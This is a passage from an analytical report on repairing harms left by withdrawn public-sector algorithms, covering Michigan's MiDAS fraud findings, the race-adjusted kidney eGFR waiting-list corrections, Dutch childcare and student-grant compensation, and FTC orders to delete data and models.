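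An agency can reduce the conflict by separating use from storage. On the day of withdrawal, it would remove the label from every working system and put one copy in a sealed archive that caseworkers cannot search. Only auditors, courts and the person concerned could get access. The archive would need to show the label itself, when an official added it, who received it and which decisions followed, since a score alone would prove little.

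The agency should keep the archive for as long as people can still make claims. For the earliest Robodebts, that could mean about 13 years. A seven-year limit like the one for the Dutch list would have destroyed the earliest records before the second settlement. But an archive with no end date would become another permanent list of suspects, so the agency should set a deletion date and extend it only for a stated reason, such as a pending lawsuit.

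A sealed archive can still leak, and London's gang list shows how far a restricted file can spread once it does. Some people may reasonably prefer to have their record erased, even if that means giving up the chance of compensation. Before deleting a record, the agency could tell the person what it holds and offer them a copy. It might still need anonymous figures to find out whether the system treated some groups worse than others.

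### Has anyone tested a shutdown procedure?

Nobody appears to have retired a real system using any of these procedures and then measured what remained. Frimpong reports no trial of the checklist, and neither organisation in the two cases that illustrate the problem used it.

Researchers could run an inexpensive first test of the checklist on a past case. They could give auditors the records that the Dutch tax administration had in February 2020, without the later findings, and ask half of them to use the checklist. If those auditors found more of the exported lists, unfinished corrections and refused payment plans that investigators later documented than the others did, the checklist would have some value. All the auditors would need to be unfamiliar with the case.

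Two auditors working separately could also estimate how many residues both had missed. Suppose one finds 20 residues, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second auditor has found half of the first one's residues. If the second auditor found half of all the residues, the total would be 30. Between them they have found 25, which would leave about five. The number missed is probably higher, because both auditors tend to find the obvious residues, such as a label in a database, and miss the same difficult ones, such as a habit that staff no longer notice.

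## How have residues been undone, and how completely?

Most institutions apparently don't try to repair a residue once it has been found. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an organisation abandoned an algorithm after using it, the organisation did not reconsider the algorithm's past decisions. As far as they could tell, for instance, nobody rescreened the résumés that a hiring tool had rejected. Most of the organisations also paid no compensation. The researchers relied on public sources, so they could have missed an agency that quietly corrected its files. But an organisation that had corrected thousands of decisions would have had good reason to publicise it.

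In exceptional cases, agencies have reopened decisions, corrected records in bulk or paid the people affected, and a US regulator has made companies delete data and models.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) is software that Michigan's unemployment agency introduced in October 2013 to process benefit claims. Until August 2015 it also decided, often without any human check, whether people had committed fraud. Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, explains what this cost them. Anyone the agency labelled a fraudster had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a person who had received $10,000 owed $50,000 before interest. MiDAS went back over claims from as early as 2007, and the agency sent the results to out-of-date addresses. Many people therefore never saw an accusation that they had 30 days to contest. (Kohl, a law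 professor, has represented some of them.)

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings itself. In January 2017, when staff had checked 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, the Associated Press (2017) reported that 93 percent of the automatic findings in those checked cases were wrong. This figure covers less than half of the cases, but people still quote it as the system's error rate.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the full results in August, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Staff had reviewed 62,784 cases in which the person had not appealed. They reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator. In total, they reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent. The rate may have been lower for investigated cases because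 investigators caught some of the software's mistakes, or because they received stronger cases to begin with, but they still got many wrong.

The review's great strength was that nobody had to request it. It finished two years after the automatic findings ended, and the agency said it would refund more than $20.8 million.

When the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed a fraud finding, the debt often remained. According to the agency, most of these people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat, so they no longer owed the penalty but could still owe the benefits. In May 2017 the agency reported that it owed a refund in only 13 percent of the cases it had reversed so far, and that it had often never collected the penalty. Other reversals involved a mistake much like Robodebt's. Employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered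 that people had not earned them in the weeks when they claimed benefits.

A review of an agency's own files can also miss facts that only the claimant knows. The agency acknowledged that new information often came up at appeal hearings. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed its decisions in 41 percent of all appeals, not just those about fraud.

Kohl reported in 2024 that the agency was still taking money from some people's wages and tax refunds because they had missed the deadline to appeal. The agency treated the findings against them as final, even if they had never received the letter. Since it had already reviewed the unappealed cases, these debts may be ones it upheld or overpayments that remained after a reversal. Kohl does not distinguish between the two.

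### The Michigan settlement

Some of the accused sued in 2015 because the agency had taken their money without a fair process. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court limited the case to people whose money the agency had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan (2022). In 2022 the court allowed them to seek damages under the state constitution, and the two sides settled for $20 million.

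A judge approved the settlement on 29 January 2024, almost eight and a half years after the automatic findings ended. The agency had estimated that the findings affected more than 40,000 people. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that only 8,205 were eligible and that 3,206 of those filed a claim. Every successful claimant was to receive more than the state had seized from them. Another 969 awards, averaging $4,131, went to members of the same group who had suffered hardships such as bankruptcy or eviction.

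One woman drove from Florida to object to the settlement because she had received nothing. The government had first seized her tax refund in April 2015, after the cut-off date. In a separate hearing, a judge had ruled that she was not entitled to benefits because she had left her job voluntarily. She denied leaving voluntarily, but the court approving the settlement could not reopen that ruling.

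Much of the damage remained after these repairs, because a hardship payment does not return a house or remove a bankruptcy from someone's credit history. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes people who lost homes and vehicles, went bankrupt and were still failing credit checks years later. Many had spent their earlier refunds on the legal fees of fighting the accusation.

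The state changed its rules. The agency put its reforms in writing in a 2017 agreement that settled another lawsuit, and legislators cut the maximum penalty from four times the benefits to the amount of the benefits. MiDAS kept running for other purposes. In 2024 the state was planning to replace it with a system from the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Home care in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho used an algorithm to cut home care budgets for disabled people. A legal settlement guaranteed that the people whose budgets it had cut would continue to receive their original amounts. Johnson and colleagues report that the lawyers who won the settlement spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time.

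Arkansas paid a total of $460,000 to three people who had sued. Hundreds of others whose care the algorithm had also cut received nothing. interRAI, the organisation that had developed the algorithm, contributed nothing to the payment.

Idaho's remedy was easier to extend to everyone because the state only needed to know each person's earlier budget. Compensation for past harm requires evidence of what each person went through, and a lawsuit by three people produces that evidence only for them. Neither money nor extra hours of care later can replace the help with washing or eating that someone has already gone without.

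### How the kidney formula delayed eligibility

US transplant centres have corrected their waiting lists in bulk because a formula overestimated Black patients' kidney function. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, along with details such as age and sex, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The result is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a lower number means worse kidney function.

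For decades the standard formulas also used race. The best-known version multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.210, and a later one by 1.159, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026), Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues write that the justification was that Black people had more muscle on average, which they call a misconception without evidence.

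The adjustment mattered because patients wait years for a kidney from a deceased donor, and those who have waited longest generally get priority. An adult's waiting time starts when their eGFR falls to 20 or below, or when they begin dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood. With a multiplier of 1.159, waiting time for a Black patient not on dialysis started only when their unadjusted eGFR fell to about 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159). With a multiplier of 1.210, the threshold was about 16.5.

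From July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, prohibited formulas that include race. This helped new patients but left the late start dates of existing ones in place. In January 2023 the network therefore gave all kidney transplant programmes a year to check their lists and request earlier dates for the Black patients affected.

### Backdating one patient's waiting time

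OPTN's *For professionals* explains that a programme had to find an old test result that was above 20 with the race adjustment and at or below 20 without it. Suppose a Black patient had these three results, where the adjustment multiplies the unadjusted result by 1.159.

| Date of test | eGFR without race | eGFR with race | Could waiting time start under the old rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 19 | 22.0 | No |
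| November 2018 | 18 | 20.9 | No |
| June 2019 | 17 | 19.7 | Yes |

The patient joined the list in June 2019 and by July 2023 had waited four years and one month. The transplant centre then found the March 2017 result, and OPTN moved the start date back to that month. This added two years and three months, for a total of six years and four months. If the centre had found only the November 2018 result, the patient would have gained seven months.

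Many laboratories had printed both numbers on the same report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, so evidence of what would have happened without the adjustment was already on file. Services Australia lacked comparable evidence for Robodebt because its records did not show which earnings it had averaged.

Real gains could be larger than in the example. Good Morning America describes a woman whose start date moved from April 2019 to 2015. The American Kidney Fund describes a man who learned in 2023 that he would be credited with four more years and received a kidney a few days later.

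### The effect on transplants

In the first year, OPTN processed waiting time corrections for 13,528 patients (Howell, 2024, *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*). The median gain was 1.7 years of waiting time, and the largest was 21 years. By April 2024, about a fifth of these patients had received a transplant, nearly all from deceased donors, though some would have received one by then without the correction.

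A study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* examined the effect of the policy using transplant records from January 2022 to June 2025. By then, 21,119 people had gained 51,061 years of waiting time, about 2.4 years each on average. When the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95 percent confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). The rate for other candidates did not change significantly. Both rates then declined slowly at the same pace, so the decline does not suggest that the benefit to Black candidates was shrinking.

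Nobody else lost out, which is a little surprising because moving one person up a queue moves others down. Doctors commenting on the study saw this as evidence against the fear that helping Black patients would hurt others. But Rohan Khazanchi, who co-wrote the study, cautioned that more kidneys had become available in those years (Oza 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*). Without the extra kidneys, some other patients might have waited longer. That would not necessarily have been unfair, because they had been ahead of people who should have been credited with more waiting time.

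### Patients who got no time back

A bulk correction can miss people, as happened at a hospital in Chicago. Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients there whom the national list had identified as possible candidates for a correction.

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Gained waiting time | 109 |
| The hospital had no qualifying test result | 104 |
| No longer on the waiting list | 26 |
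| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Some of the 104 may never have had a result in the affected range, for example because their kidneys failed quickly. Others had probably been tested at clinics or emergency departments whose records the hospital could not see. The correction therefore worked best for people with regular medical care. Khazanchi worries that it may even have worsened some inequalities by favouring those patients over people who became very ill before anyone tested them.

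Across the country, 32 percent of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year (Glasgow, 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*). The share of patients with corrected times also varied between transplant centres, perhaps because some had more patients with a valid claim or because others searched less thoroughly.

All 230 active programmes had confirmed to OPTN that they had submitted every required correction. This established that they had completed the procedure, but not how thoroughly they had searched for old results. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) sets out stricter rules that took effect in September 2025. Programmes must now write down which sources they will search, record whether they found evidence, and tell each patient the outcome.

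The policy covered only people on the list, so it could not help a patient who had died before 2023, or whose doctor never referred them because the formula made their kidneys look healthy enough. For those it did help, an earlier start date improved their place in the queue but could not undo the extra time they had spent on dialysis.

### Dutch families who had to apply

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, victims had to apply for compensation themselves. Parents could apply until the end of 2023, and about 69,500 did, according to the central government, Rijksoverheid. Officials checked each application quickly, then assessed it in full. Parents they recognised as victims received at least €30,000.

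The Tweede Kamer was told that compensation averaged about €40,400 after the full assessment. This compensation is unusually broad because it covers material and non-material harm as well as wrongly reclaimed benefits. Johnson and colleagues found no system owner in their sample that had paid for psychological or other non-material harm. The government had also nearly finished cancelling victims' public debts and paying off their arrears on private debts.

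By the end of 2025, about six years after the tax administration stopped using its risk algorithm, officials had assessed more than 69,000 applications, with some hard-to-reach parents left for 2026. The assessments did not end the disputes. In March 2026 the upper house of parliament published figures showing almost 70,000 decisions in total and nearly 14,000 parents who had objected to a rejection (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Parents who had suffered further losses could claim for them separately, and the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) was still working on that part of the scheme.

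Frimpong cites more than 1,600 cases in which youth-protection services took children from their homes after the financial trouble began. The state can return a child to their parents, but neither that nor any payment can restore the years they spent apart.

### Dutch students and unlawfully obtained evidence

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, is a useful comparison because the government tried to avoid repeating the childcare operation. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO checked whether some recipients still lived with their parents. It chose whom to investigate using a risk score based on type of education, age and the distance between the student's address and another address. Investigators then visited homes and questioned neighbours.

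DUO stopped using the score in June 2023, after reports by the news programme NOS op 3 and the investigative journalists of Investico. The education minister concluded from an outside investigation that the checks had indirectly discriminated, and apologised.

In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every fine and reclaimed grant resulting from these checks since 2012. Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks* calls the refunds unconditional. Students did not have to prove they had lived at the address they gave.

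The education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) expected judges to disregard the evidence from home visits because DUO had selected the students unlawfully. A court had already disregarded such evidence in one case, brought by a woman who was also a victim of the childcare scandal. Without that evidence, the original decisions could not stand, whether or not a particular student had cheated. The minister acknowledged that some people who had deliberately abused the grant would therefore get money too, and called this socially undesirable.

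Michigan instead reconsidered each fraud finding and kept the debts of people it judged to have received too much. This avoids rewarding people who owed the money, but it depends on the agency judging the cases correctly the second time. A blanket reversal costs more in undeserved payments but gives the agency fewer chances to repeat its mistakes. It was also affordable for DUO. Ad Valvas' *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* puts the expected cost at €61 million for about 10,000 people, or roughly €6,100 each.

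Even a blanket reversal was slow. DUO made its first repayments in September 2025, more than two years after it stopped using the score. In June 2026 the ministry was still reporting to parliament on its progress (Ministerie van OCW, *Stand van de Uitvoering OCW 2026*, 2026).

Refunds also didn't cover the further financial and non-financial damage that the ministry has accepted students could have suffered. By April 2026 the government planned to pay €2,000 to each student it had fined, according to a parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (Boomsma, 2026). A flat sum is quick to administer, but it will be too much for students who were barely affected and far too little for those who had to give up their studies.

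### Deleting data and models

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can require a company to delete an algorithm as well as stop using it. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models that the company had developed from users' photos. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it could have kept what it had learned from them, as Facebook did when it gave up facial recognition.

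The FTC can also combine deletion with a ban on use. Johnson and colleagues mention a 2023 FTC order that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The order also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

Compliance with a deletion order is hard to verify because an inspector has to establish that no copy exists anywhere. The inspector can check the servers the company lists, its backups and its records of which suppliers received the data. But a copy on an employee's laptop, or with a supplier the company forgot to mention, would not appear in any of these. The Dutch tax administration faced this problem when it asked outside recipients to delete information from its fraud list and had to rely largely on their cooperation.

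Checking whether data has been removed from a model is harder still, since the model doesn't store the original data in a form that anyone can look up, but engineers can test for traces. Suppose a company says it has retrained its model without 1,000 deleted photos. An inspector could run the new model on those photos and on 1,000 similar ones that were never in its training data. If it recognised 95 percent of the first set and 80 percent of the second, the company had probably used the deleted photos. If the rates were the same, the company might have complied, or the photos might have had too little influence to detect. The test also requires someone to keep copies of the deleted photos.

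Deletion is useful mainly for preventing future harm. It stops a company from building new products on data it should not have had, but it does not help people the old model misidentified.

### Which repairs depend on people coming forward?

| Case | Main repair | Time from withdrawal | Who was missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS fraud findings | Review of unappealed cases | 2 years | People with facts missing from the files |
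| MiDAS settlement | Payment on application | Over 8 years | People whose money the agency took before the cut-off, and those who did not claim |
| Kidney waiting lists | Earlier start dates | Up to 1.5 years for the first round | People without old test results or not on the list |
| Childcare benefits | Payment after application and assessment | About 6 years for assessments | Parents who did not apply in time |
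| Student grants | Reversal of all decisions | Over 2 years to the first repayments | People with losses beyond the fine or grant |

An agency can repair a decision from its records if they show whom the decision affected and what the result should have been. The kidney programmes had both pieces of information when they could find an old laboratory report. Idaho had each person's earlier budget. DUO didn't need to know what each result should have been because it cancelled every decision, and British exam boards did much the same when they replaced the A-level grades within days.

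Records seldom show what happened to people afterwards. Michigan knew how much it had taken from someone's wages, but not whether that person had then lost their home. People have to come forward to be compensated for such losses, and many do not. Only 39 percent of those eligible for the Michigan settlement claimed, and fewer than a third of the people with unlawful Robodebts registered for the second Robodebt settlement.

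The two approaches work better together. An agency could first cancel the decision and refund the money without being asked, then invite people to claim for anything else. The Robodebt refunds came close to this for people still on benefits. The Dutch childcare scheme also offered a fixed sum followed by individual claims, but it required people to apply first, which could exclude them from both.

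Some losses, such as a period without care, are irreversible from the start. Others become irreversible while an institution decides what to do. A seized tax refund is easy to return in the first month, but after a few years the person may have gone bankrupt without it. The nine patients in Chicago died before the hospital checked whether it owed them an earlier place on the list.
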